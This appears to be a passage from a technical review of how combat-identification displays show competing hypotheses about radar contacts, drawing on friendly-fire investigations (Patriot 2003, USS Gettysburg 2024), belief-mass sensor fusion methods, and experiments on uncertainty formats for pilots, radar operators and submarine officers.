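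In the Defense Science Board's account, by contrast, the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. The public summary of Central Command's investigation does not show which account is right. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the summary gives no reason for the misidentification. The two accounts would require a display to list different hypotheses. If the radar was tracking the jet, the missing hypothesis was "friendly aircraft", but if Hawley is right, it was "nothing there". A list of aircraft and missile types would then have left out the correct explanation, however carefully engineers had calibrated it.

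Two batteries identified the track as an incoming missile. If the same interference affected both radars, both identifications came from one error, and the second was not independent confirmation of the first.

The tactical director needed a plain warning about the mode the batteries were in, because even a good list of explanations would not have shown him that readying a launcher would fire it.

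### Automation and training

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's largely automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The Board asked for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It did not specify that the displays should show alternative classifications.

Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the soldiers. Central Command found that the soldiers had violated launch procedures in the F/A-18 case, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks these judgments were hindsight, and that both crews carried out "rote drills" and trusted the system without question because the Army had trained them to. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in this view,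 but the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that crews learned to trust the system.

The Army later taught operators to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications, which is close to how people are meant to use a competing-hypothesis display. But Hawley reports that training did not get much longer, and that operators still made similar errors in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. A crew that lacks the expertise to question one classification may not be much better at choosing between two.

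### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two Navy F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more missiles. The cruiser's first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. Its second, fired about a minute later, passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation in detail.

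The Gettysburg's IFF system had been failing intermittently, at times showing out-of-date returns on the screen. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable. The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had started their shift while the jets were on their way back.

Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Air Force Times (2025) reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The "unknown" tag conveys uncertainty but doesn't list possible explanations. A crew that expected missiles and thought its own aircraft had landed probably considered only the possibility that the jets were missiles.

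A display that kept "returning F/A-18" on the screen might have prompted someone to check with the carrier. But it would have needed to account for the state of the ship's own equipment, because a missing IFF reply is very weak evidence when the ship's IFF is broken. It would also have needed an independent count of the aircraft still in the air. If the software had relied on the crew's belief that every jet had landed, it would have given "returning F/A-18" a prior of zero, which no later evidence could raise under Bayes' rule.

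Other failures were not display problems. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group and had missed the planning for that day's strikes on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people did not step in to correct a mistake. At about the time of the first shot, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks where others had identified a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Although some people now had the right explanation, the group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

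The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ship's combat system, and has found that the IFF problem affected other ships too.

Two friendly-fire cases from 2026 add little so far. In March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* points to a fighter as the likely shooter. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central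 Command calls "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that a full investigation is under way. By early December, neither government had published findings on how these aircraft were misidentified, so it is not yet known whether a display contributed.

### Is there time to compare?

The main argument for a single label is that a crew under missile attack may have no time to weigh explanations. Fortune (2024) notes that Houthi fire has sometimes left sailors "just seconds" to decide. Hawley, a critic of automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control each step, and that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who tried. Patriot's record in 2003 supports him. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas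 they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as certain successes and one as probable, and none of the missiles did any damage. Hesitation can also get people killed, as it did on the USS Stark.

The errors, however, did not happen in seconds.

| Incident | Time available |
|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Less than four minutes from the captain learning of a possible threat to firing |
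| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute to decide |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not stated by Hawley, but long enough for an order to ready the launchers |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | About one minute between the first shot and the second |

An operator with one minute can read "anti-radiation missile, or aircraft with no IFF" but may not have time to investigate which is correct. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not need to investigate. The British board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A second hypothesis could have helped the crew most by giving them a reason to wait for the next few radar updates. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so the display would also have had to show how long they could safely hold fire.

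In the Gettysburg case, Navy investigators found that watchstanders had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The finding covers people across the whole strike group, some of whom had more time than the captain, and the investigators already knew what the tracks were. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the crew could only have acted on a single label.

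These timelines come from a handful of mistakes, and a crew facing a real sea-skimming missile may have much less time, which is a reason to fit the display to the time available. Software that tracks a contact can estimate when it will arrive. It could show one label and a recommended action when only seconds remain, and add the leading alternative and the observation most likely to distinguish the two when there is a minute or more. A crew under ballistic missile attack would lose nothing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have seen that an aircraft descending towards its own base also fitted the track.

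## Combining conflicting sensor reports: the Johns Hopkins identification model

Before a screen can show alternatives, software has to combine the sensor reports behind them, which may be vague, contradict each other or belong to a different aircraft. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, sets out a method for doing this. He works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a US defence research centre, and designed the method for over-the-horizon targeting, where evidence is scarce and often arrives late. It has to handle four problems:

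- Evidence can be imprecise. A speed measurement may rule out a helicopter without distinguishing an airliner from a fighter.
- A report may belong to a different track. On the Vincennes, the military transponder code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.
- Sources can conflict, with each supporting a different identity.
- The true identity may be missing from the system's list. If Hawley is right that interference caused the false track in the 2003 F/A-18 case, the missing entry was "nothing there".

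### Belief mass

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every individual type, whereas belief mass can be assigned to a set of types. In one of Farrell's examples, a sensor estimates an object's maximum speed. About 90% of the estimate's bell curve lies in the range for fixed-wing aircraft and 10% in the range for missiles. The software therefore assigns a mass of 0.9 to the set "civil or military fixed-wing aircraft" and 0.1 to "missile". It does not have to guess how to split the 0.9 between civil and military aircraft, which the speed estimate cannot distinguish.

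To combine two reports, the software multiplies each mass in one report by each mass in the other, then assigns each product by one of two rules. The conjunctive ("and") rule gives the product to the types that both sets contain. If one report puts 0.9 on "airliner or fighter" and another puts 0.8 on "fighter or missile", "fighter" gets 0.72. This rule assumes that both reports are reliable and belong to the same track. The disjunctive ("or") rule gives the product to all the types in either set, so the 0.72 would go to "airliner, fighter or missile". It assumes only that at least one report is right.

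Under the conjunctive rule, two sets with no type in common send their product to the empty set, which contains none of the listed types. Dempster–Shafer theory, an older way of using belief mass, removes this mass and scales up the rest until it totals 1. The transferable belief model, which Philippe Smets published in 1990, keeps it. When someone has to make a decision, the model converts the masses into probabilities by splitting each set's mass equally among its members:

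P(type) = [sum of (mass ÷ number of types in the set) over every set containing the type] ÷ (1 − mass on the empty set)

The equal split is also an assumption. With no evidence about an object, a system starts with all its mass on the whole list, which avoids giving each type an equal prior, but the conversion brings equal priors back. If engineers list 20 types of fighter and 5 types of airliner, the screen shows "fighter, 80%" before any evidence arrives, even in an area where most aircraft are airliners.

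### When two sensors contradict each other

Farrell defends the model with a well-known puzzle from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient's headache is caused by a migraine, and another is 99% sure that it is caused by an allergy, but each allows a 1% chance of a stroke. Standard methods of combining their opinions give a stroke a probability of 100%.

The same thing can happen with aircraft. Suppose a radar gives an object 0.99 for "fighter" and 0.01 for "airliner", while a camera gives it 0.99 for "drone" and 0.01 for "airliner".

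| | Camera: drone 0.99 | Camera: airliner 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: fighter 0.99 | 0.9801 to the empty set | 0.0099 to the empty set |
| Radar: airliner 0.01 | 0.0099 to the empty set | 0.0001 to "airliner" |

Dempster–Shafer theory discards the contradictory 0.9999 and scales up what remains, so "airliner" gets 0.0001 ÷ 0.0001, or 100%, although both sensors rated it very unlikely. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the software treats the sensors' numbers as likelihoods. The transferable belief model leaves "airliner" at 0.0001 and puts 0.9999 on the empty set. Farrell considers this more sensible because he takes it to mean that the true identity is almost certainly not on the list.

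This advantage disappears when the software converts the masses into probabilities. The formula divides by 1 − 0.9999, or 0.0001, so "airliner" returns to 100%. Farrell does not take his medical example this far. An officer who sees only the converted probabilities is no better off than with the older method, so a display must show the conflict separately. It could, for example, replace the percentages with a warning that the radar reports a fighter but the camera reports a drone.

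The conversion can hide doubt even when there is only one sensor. In another of Farrell's examples, an electronic sensor identifies a military aircraft with some confidence, and the software puts the rest of the mass on the empty set. If the confidence is 0.6, the conversion gives 0.6 ÷ 0.6, and the screen shows "military aircraft, 100%". If the software instead put the remaining 0.4 on the whole list, the screen would show 68%, because two of the ten types in Farrell's sample list are military aircraft.

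The conflict figure can also mislead by rising when sensors agree. If two sensors both report "fighter" at 0.9 and "airliner" at 0.1, the software still puts 0.18 on the empty set, because it multiplies each sensor's "fighter" value by the other's "airliner" value and adds the results. After ten identical reports, the figure reaches 0.65. Officers therefore need to see which reports clash as well as the total.

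### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would attribute this result to the inputs. The radar assigned zero probability to "drone", which means that a drone could never produce its reading, and the camera likewise ruled out a fighter. If both are right, an airliner is the only listed type left, and its 100% probability is correct. But real sensors make mistakes, so the software should give every type at least a small likelihood. The table below assumes equal priors and moves a little probability from the type each sensor rated most likely to the type it had ruled out.

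| Allowance for the ruled-out type | Fighter | Drone | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50% | 1% |

The size of the allowance matters, so engineers need to use realistic error rates and not just any number above zero.

The Bayesian can also add "something else" to the list. Suppose that 1% of objects belong to an unlisted type, that the three listed types share the rest equally, and that an unlisted object would produce each of these readings 30% of the time. With the allowance of 1 in 100, the contradictory readings raise the probability of "something else" from 1% to 12%, and "fighter" and "drone" get 44% each.

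These figures help to show whether the conflict comes from an unlisted hypothesis or a faulty source. If the object is a fighter, the camera was wrong, and if it is a drone, the radar was wrong, so there is an 87% chance that exactly one sensor made a mistake. The chance of an unlisted type is 12%. Other assumptions would change these probabilities, but the mass on the empty set cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Farrell can read it as a missing hypothesis only because the conjunctive rule assumes that both sources are reliable. The mass would also be 0.9999 if the camera were faulty, or if it worked but was pointed at a different object.

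Researchers have proposed many other ways to handle the conflicting mass. Florea, Dezert and colleagues compare several in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*. These methods produce very different screens for the radar and camera when any mass that remains on a set is split equally among its members.

| Rule | Where the conflicting mass goes | Fighter | Drone | Airliner |
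|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Shafer | To whatever the sources agree on | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Transferable belief model | To the empty set, until the conversion removes it | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Yager | To the whole list | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Dubois and Prade | To the set of types in dispute | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Proportional redistribution | Back to the types in dispute, in proportion to their support | 50% | 50% | Under 0.1% |

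Florea and colleagues argue that better inputs do not solve the problem, because some sources are human experts facing a situation that has never occurred before, and nobody can estimate their reliability in advance. This is a good argument about intelligence reports but a weaker one about radars, which engineers can test.

They also simulated 25 reports of radio and radar emissions from one of 135 possible targets, with a 30% chance that each report was false. All four rules ranked the true target first. Dempster–Shafer gave it nearly all the probability, while the other three left a noticeable probability on a near-identical target. The researchers consider this a weakness of Dempster–Shafer, but one simulated run cannot show which rule's probabilities were better calibrated.

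### When tracks cross

Sound evidence can also end up attached to the wrong aircraft. Suppose track A has a mass of 0.9 on "fighter" and 0.1 on "airliner", and track B has the reverse. The two aircraft then fly so close together that the radar cannot tell which is which. Farrell notes that systems have traditionally done one of two things. Some marked both tracks "unknown", which threw away what the crew had learned. Others left the labels alone, which made each one 50% likely to be wrong. He applies the disjunctive rule instead:

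- "Fighter" gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- "Airliner" gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- "Fighter or airliner" gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Both tracks receive these masses, which convert to 50% for each type, and keep them after separating. Suppose a sensor then observes track B and reports "airliner" at 0.9 and "fighter" at 0.1. The conjunctive rule gives 0.819 to "airliner", 0.091 to "fighter" and 0.09 to the empty set. After conversion, track B is back to 90% airliner.

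Farrell suggests that the system can also make the "powerful deduction" that if one track turns out to be civilian, the other must be the adversary. But his formulas apply the new report only to the track the sensor observed, so track A would stay at 50%. To make the deduction, software would have to keep a joint record of the possibilities for both tracks.

| Probability that the track is a fighter | Track A | Track B |
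|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 90% | 10% |
| After the crossing | 50% | 50% |
| After the new report on B, with Farrell's formulas | 50% | 10% |
| After the new report on B, with a joint record | 76% | 10% |

Even if the sensor proved that track B was an airliner, the probability that track A is hostile would rise only to 82%, because both aircraft could be airliners. Displaying that track A "must" be hostile would overstate the evidence.

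The method also handles evidence that arrives late. In Farrell's example, an image taken at minute 70 reaches the system at minute 150. The software looks up which tracks were clearly separate at minute 70 and matches the image to one of them. It then works forward in time and finds that this track merged with another at minute 140, so the image changes the identification of both. Without this step, an officer might see a picture of an enemy aircraft beside a track that now belongs to a civilian one.

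### How detailed should the label be?

Farrell tested his method on a hierarchy of 754 types, using real evidence about an object's maximum speed, maximum altitude and friend-or-foe status. Nineteen types remained possible. He thought a list of 19 could overwhelm an operator, so his software searches for a broader level of the hierarchy that conveys nearly the same information.

At the next level up, two of the 34 categories covered exactly these 19 types, so the software could show two labels without losing information. One level higher, a single category covered all 19. But Farrell's figures imply that this category covered about 57 types in total, three times as many as the evidence supported, so the software stopped at two labels.

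This shortens the list sensibly, but it treats every confusion between types as equally serious. In Farrell's crossing example, the two tied types are the only members of their category, so he reports the category instead, with a probability of 100%. If the types were "fighter" and "airliner", the screen would show "aircraft, 100%" and leave out the distinction an officer most needs before firing. Designers could prevent this by separating civilian from military objects at the top of the hierarchy, so that no lower category could cover both.

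### How the conversion changes what the operator sees

The equal split is only one way to turn belief mass into probabilities. In Sudano's combat-identification case, the sensors assigned only a third of the mass to single identities and the rest to sets such as "friend or neutral". Conversion formulas divide the rest differently, and one of them drops "hostile" from the screen.

| | Friend | Neutral | Unknown | Hostile |
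|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on this identity alone | 16% | 14% | 1% | 2% |
| Mass on every set that includes it | 73% | 64% | 39% | 26% |
| Probability with an equal split | 40% | 34% | 15% | 11% |
| Probability with the formula that drops "hostile" | 54% | 39% | 3% | 4% |

The formula in the last row divides each set's mass in proportion to its members' final probabilities, so identities that already have strong support receive most of the shared mass. Sudano sees this as an advantage because an operator has less to consider when fewer identities exceed the display threshold. But the sensors have not supplied any more information. Their evidence is compatible with any probability of "hostile" from 2% to 26%, and a screen could show that range.

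Knowing the type of aircraft might not help either. The best-supported type in this example was an F-16, and a neutral country in the area had 24 of them.

### Other approaches to conflict

Farrell, Sudano, and Florea and colleagues report no tests with operators. The same is true of an earlier aid for submarines and a 2026 method for fighter pilots, although both offer useful ideas for displaying conflict.

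Mansell (2013), in *A Target Classification Decision Aid*, describes Horizon, a 1990s prototype that helps a submarine's sonar team classify other vessels. Before combining reports, Horizon can move part of each report's mass to the whole list. It moves nothing if the operator rates the source "certain", 20% for "probable" and 40% for "possible". Its screen then shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis, along with the evidence that does neither. If it rated the radar and camera from the earlier example "probable" and used the Dempster–Shafer rule, the screen would show:

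| | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| Drone | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| Airliner | 1% | 88% | 11% |

The disagreement is now easy to see, and "airliner" is no longer the top result. The improvement comes from allowing for sensor errors, as in the Bayesian reply. Horizon also highlights the report that most influenced the result, so the operator can remove it and recalculate.

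Mansell acknowledges that these discounts can make a result inconclusive, and suggests that operators could then repeat the calculation without them. This is risky because removing the allowance for error can bring back false certainty when the evidence is most evenly balanced.

Horizon can also use Smets's approach and show the conflicting mass as "unknown". Mansell says a high value may mean that the evidence conflicts, the database lacks the target, or the target is disguising its signature. An operator would respond differently to each, so a high value is mainly a reason to investigate. Mansell tried the software on a limited set of synthetic data.

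NATO's identification standard, STANAG 4162, uses Bayes' rule instead of belief mass. Bodenmüller extends the Bayesian process to naval and ground command systems and adds sources such as friendly-force tracking and the identification signals that ships broadcast. The standard's 2009 edition, *Identification Data Combining Process*, includes a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies", so it allows for sources that are not independent. NATO has since replaced that edition. Stroscher and Schneider built their air-defence prototype on an earlier draft of the standard.

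A system can use both Bayes' rule and belief mass. Peri's *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* describes an earlier Johns Hopkins testbed that used both to identify aircraft types.

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) let software answer with a pair of easily confused target types. Three classifiers judge each second of a target's flight. If they disagree over whether it is a bomber or an airliner, the conflicting mass goes to "bomber or airliner". The researchers think this is safer for a pilot than a wrong answer. They chose only two pairs in advance, this one and "civilian or military helicopter", so the method has no similar answer when the classifiers disagree over whether a target is a fighter or a drone.

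The method was right 88% of the time on simulated flights by eight types of target, compared with 85% for standard Dempster–Shafer fusion. But the researchers counted an answer as right if it included the true type, so some of the gain may come from less specific answers. The simulation also gave bombers and airliners the same range of speeds, up to 105 metres per second, which is less than half an airliner's normal cruising speed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the method would confuse real bombers and airliners.

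The software also labels each target's intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. Intent can change during a flight, so old and new evidence may conflict even if each was correct at the time. When the conflict becomes too large, Bhutia and colleagues' method discards the old evidence. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 85% for standard fusion, but a classifier that judged each second separately also scored 93%.

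The intent label can hide the uncertainty that the paired answer was meant to preserve. The software treats "bomber or airliner" as a medium threat, and its rules can label a medium threat "hostile" if it is pointing at the pilot's aircraft and closing in. A pilot who saw only that label would not know that the target might be an airliner.

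## Experiments with identity probabilities on cockpit, radar and sonar screens

The Navy's test of the TADMUS prototype changed the whole screen at once, so it could not show which part helped. Several smaller experiments varied only how a screen showed uncertainty, for instance as a percentage, a word or a faded icon. In two of them, the display changed how quickly people decided or how readily they called an object hostile, but it did not make them right more often.

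### Words, bars and percentages beside a pilot's options

In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft designers planned software advisers that would suggest actions to fighter pilots. Selcon's *Decision Support in the Cockpit* (1990) tested whether such an adviser should show the probability that each option was right. Participants made realistic driving and navigation decisions with and without these probabilities. They decided faster and felt more confident when the probabilities clearly favoured one option, but when the probabilities were close together, they took longer than they did with none at all.

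That delay is not necessarily a fault, because an officer who hesitates when the screen shows a 41% probability each for a fighter and an airliner has understood the display. The delay does harm only if the officer has no time to spare or could have used the time better.

In *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, Endsley and Kiris (1993) compared several formats for showing a simulated adviser's confidence in every option. They tested 45 US Air Force pilots and 45 students. Each person looked at ten still pictures of a cockpit's tactical display and chose one of three attacks, such as "attack target no. 2" or "attack all". Each then made six choices about car journeys. Different participants saw the adviser's confidence in different formats.

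| How the adviser's confidence appeared | Average decision time |
|---|---|
| A word: high, medium or low | 10.0 seconds |
| A rank: 1, 2 or 3 | 12.3 seconds |
| Not shown | 12.9 seconds |
| A bar, like a thermometer | 14.0 seconds |
| A percentage | 14.7 seconds |

These averages cover both tasks and both groups. People who saw words were significantly faster than everyone else. People who saw percentages or bars were significantly slower than those who saw no information in the attack task, but not in the driving task.

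The statistics make these differences look more certain than they are. The analysis treated about 1,400 answers as independent, although each person gave up to 16 of them. If the groups were equal in size, only nine pilots and nine students saw each format, so a few slow people in one group could create a difference that looks like an effect of the format.

The format did not significantly affect which options people chose or how confident they were in their choices. In the attack task, the students missed the best option 42% of the time and the pilots missed it 23% of the time. Someone guessing among three options would miss the best one 67% of the time, so the students must have got some help from the pictures or the list of options, although Endsley and Kiris suspect they were simply guessing. The students did not do better when they could see the adviser's confidence. Endsley and Kiris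 suggest that they may not have trusted the adviser or may not have cared about the outcome.

Many pilots have said that they want to see such probabilities, but Endsley and Kiris conclude that designers might do better with a method that does not rely on them. That is reasonable for an aid that recommends attacks, but it is less clear that it applies to identification, because the percentages in the experiment rated actions. A pilot who sees 63% beside "attack all" cannot tell whether the doubt is about what the targets are or about the tactics. The experiment also could not show whether pilots trusted the adviser enough to follow bad advice, because it treated the adviser's top recommendation as the best choice.

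The faster formats also leave out information that an officer may need. Ranks of 1, 2 and 3 look the same whether the probabilities are 58%, 29% and 13% or 34%, 33% and 33%. With words, if "high" starts at 50%, explanations at 51% and 49% get different labels, although the evidence hardly separates them. People may therefore decide faster with words partly because they don't notice that a decision is close.

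### Faded icons, and whether to add a number

A radar screen may show dozens of contacts, which leaves little room for a list beside each one, but an icon can show the probability itself. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested degraded or blended icons that showed how likely a radar contact was to be hostile or friendly. In their first study, participants could sort and rank icons from five sets by how much uncertainty they represented.

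The researchers then used three of these sets in a second experiment, in which participants had to identify contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly. The screen showed degraded icons alone, degraded icons with numerical probabilities, or ordinary icons with numerical probabilities. People who saw only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest.

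Chung and Wark (2016), in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, write that adding text about confidence to the graphic made target identification worse, and suggest that the extra text may have overloaded people. The added text was a numerical probability. Their claim is stronger than the result Finger and Bisantz report, which is an advantage for the plain icons on only some measures.

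The number could have hindered people in several ways. The icon already showed roughly how likely the contact was to be hostile, so people may not have needed the number's extra precision to choose between two answers, but reading it still took effort. They might also have stopped to check that the number and the icon agreed. These explanations are plausible, but the results do not show which is right.

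Later experiments make it doubtful that numbers do much harm. In *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, 2011), numerical labels had little effect on people's performance. *Displaying uncertainty* (Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch, 2005) also found few differences between formats, and that people could use non-numerical displays in much the same way as numerical ones. A number beside a good graphic is probably redundant more often than harmful.

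The division between text and graphics does not explain the results well either. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the fastest format was a word and one of the slowest was a bar. The percentage and the bar both gave more detail, which seems to take longer to read. But detail can also help, as Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch found that performance improved when the display was more specific. Endsley and Kiris's participants took longer over the detailed formats without choosing better, perhaps because they gave the adviser little weight in any format.

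How much detail an officer needs depends on the decision. Finger and Bisantz used 13 icons to cover the range from friendly to hostile. If evenly spaced, the icons would be about eight percentage points apart, which is fine enough to show which side of 50% a contact is on. But if command considers a wrongful shot ten times as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold for firing is 91%. Contacts that are 88% and 95% likely to be hostile would get the same icon, although the officer should fire only at the second. A number would show the difference, if engineers could calibrate it that finely.

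A blended icon shows competing hypotheses compactly, because the viewer can see both "friendly" and "hostile" in it. But it works for only two hypotheses. A blend of fighter, airliner and friendly military aircraft would be hard to read, and a merely faint icon would show that the identity was uncertain but not what the alternatives were.

Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, propose that a display should show uncertainty in the same form as the problem. They tested 15 US submarine officers, who had to decide when they knew another vessel's position well enough to fire a torpedo. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound's source but not its distance, so many positions fit the same data. The chance of a hit was 80% when the screen showed the possible solutions on maps and plots, and 62% when it showed them in a table.

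The format may not explain the whole difference, because the spatial version also contained more information than the table, which listed only the most likely solutions. It is also unclear why the reported hits and misses add up to 37, when 15 officers completing two scenarios each would have produced only 30.

Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite Finger and Bisantz's icons as further support for their rule, reasoning that radar identification is a spatial task. But participants in that experiment had to judge whether a contact was hostile, not where it was. Identity has no natural shape or position on a map, so the rule gives little guidance on how to show it.

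### Visible uncertainty can make people readier to fire

It might seem that an officer who sees the doubt about a contact will be slower to shoot. Two experiments point the other way.

Bisantz and colleagues had people play a missile-defence game. Objects moved towards a city, and the player had to decide whether to destroy each one before it arrived. Some were missiles, and others were harmless birds and planes. The game offered uncertain information about what each object was, in one of these forms:

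- a solid icon of the most likely type;
- an icon of the most likely type, with its transparency showing how uncertain the classification was;
- an icon whose transparency showed the probability that the object was a missile;
- a display that let the player switch among these views.

Each form came with or without a numerical probability. When players could see the probabilities, either in the icons or as numbers, they fired at objects that were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles.

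One explanation is that players who see only a solid missile icon wait because they cannot tell a 45% chance from a 95% chance, while players who see the probability can choose a threshold and fire as soon as an object's probability crosses it. Whether the lower threshold was a good choice depends on the game's penalties for the two kinds of error. In a real air-defence unit, the same change in behaviour could mean more shots at airliners.

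In the second experiment, reported in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro and colleagues, 2014), 22 experienced air traffic operators identified objects and ranked them by priority in an air-defence task. One group saw the uncertainty of each object's position as a half-transparent circle, the accuracy of the other sensor readings as line thickness, and the quality of the track as a score between 0 and 1. The other group saw the same data without these additions. Neither group saw a probability for any identity.

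Operators who saw the uncertainty changed their minds less often before settling on an identity. They also gave objects higher priorities and more often labelled them "hostile" or "suspect". They took no longer, reported no heavier workload and felt about as confident as the other operators. Riveiro and colleagues found no significant difference in correct detections, missed threats or false alarms. Chung and Wark's summary, that the aided group "identified more hostile and suspect targets", could therefore mislead readers into thinking that this group found more of the real threats.

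That result does not rule out a real difference in accuracy. If the groups were the same size, each had 11 people, and a comparison that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large. The experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in false alarms caused by the extra hostile labels.

Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when they are uncertain and safety is at stake. This can be a sensible precaution, but it shifts the estimate of what an object is in the wrong direction. Less reliable sensor evidence should move the estimate back towards the prior, which in most airspace favours a harmless aircraft. Suppose the officer in the earlier radar example learns that the ship's query equipment is faulty, so silence is equally likely from every type of aircraft. The probability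 of a fighter then falls from 58% to 4%.

A "suspect" label could still be useful if everyone who reads it understands it as "look at this one again", but someone later in the process could mistake it for evidence. If a display shows how uncertain the sensors are but not what that implies for each hypothesis, the officer has to do the hardest part of the reasoning. These operators seem to have followed a rule of caution instead.

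### What a second possibility adds

When a display shows only two hypotheses, "hostile, 70%" already implies "friendly, 30%", so printing the second line adds no information for a careful reader. It may still change what people do. Johnson and colleagues found that people tend to treat an uncertain statement as true, and a second line makes the alternative harder to forget.

When the display names aircraft types, the second line can contain essential information. The table applies the firing thresholds from the radar example to three invented contacts and, as before, leaves out the option of waiting.

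| Most probable type | Second possibility | Chance that it is hostile | Fire if a wrongful shot is ten times as bad? | Fire if missing an attacker is ten times as bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighter, 70% | Enemy bomber, 30% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Enemy fighter, 70% | Airliner, 30% | 70% | No | Yes |
| Airliner, 60% | Enemy fighter, 40% | 40% | No | Yes |

A screen that showed only the most probable type would make the first two contacts look identical, although an officer who put great weight on avoiding a wrongful shot should fire at only one of them. The second line gives that officer a reason to hold fire on the other. For the third contact, the second line is a good reason for alarm. An officer who saw only "airliner, 60%" might stop watching it, unaware of the 40% chance that it is an enemy fighter.

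Showing a second possibility should therefore make people more cautious about firing when that possibility is harmless and less cautious when it is dangerous. One display in the missile game comes close to the dangerous case. It drew every object as a missile of varying transparency, so players could see a 40% chance of a missile even when the object was more likely to be a plane. A solid icon of the most likely type would have shown only the plane. Players' readiness to fire at less likely missiles fits this reasoning, but the same change appeared with the other ways of showing probabilities, so the second possibility cannot be the whole explanation.

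Neither the missile game nor Finger and Bisantz's radar task compared responses to the same top identity with and without a second one listed below it. A direct test would show some pilots "enemy fighter, 70%" and others "enemy fighter, 70%; airliner, 30%", and count how many in each group fired. It would also need a version that listed another enemy aircraft second. Otherwise a drop in firing might only mean that a longer label made people hesitate.

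### Do expertise and task explain the differences?

Expertise explains part of the pattern. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, words significantly sped up the students but not the pilots. In the submarine study, the spatial display raised the hit rate only among officers who did not teach tactics. They hit 75% of the time with it, close to the experts' 84%. The experts did equally well with either display. Kirschenbaum and colleagues think experts have practised enough to work with whatever they are given.

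Chung and Wark describe two studies of marines that fit this view, although the studies varied how uncertain the situation was instead of how the screen showed it. In the first, inexperienced marines were more likely to wait when they knew less about the enemy's position and strength, while experienced marines took about the same time regardless. The second study put 52 marines in a simulated command post. The experienced ones acted faster early in the battle, when uncertainty was high, and chose better courses of action.

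However, these comparisons included only seven experts in the submarine study and probably nine pilots for each of Endsley and Kiris's formats, so an effect on experts could have gone unnoticed. Riveiro and colleagues' operators were also experienced, and the display clearly changed how they labelled objects. Expertise may protect people from a clumsy format, but the display may still change how much evidence they require before they call something hostile.

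The task also matters, because a format should make the most difference when the displayed estimate is a person's main source of information, as it probably was for the radar icons and in the missile game. A pilot looking at a tactical picture can form a view without the adviser, and Endsley and Kiris think their participants combined its figures with their own reasoning. This cannot explain the students' results, though, because they knew nothing about air combat and had good reason to use the adviser's figures, yet seeing them did not improve their choices.

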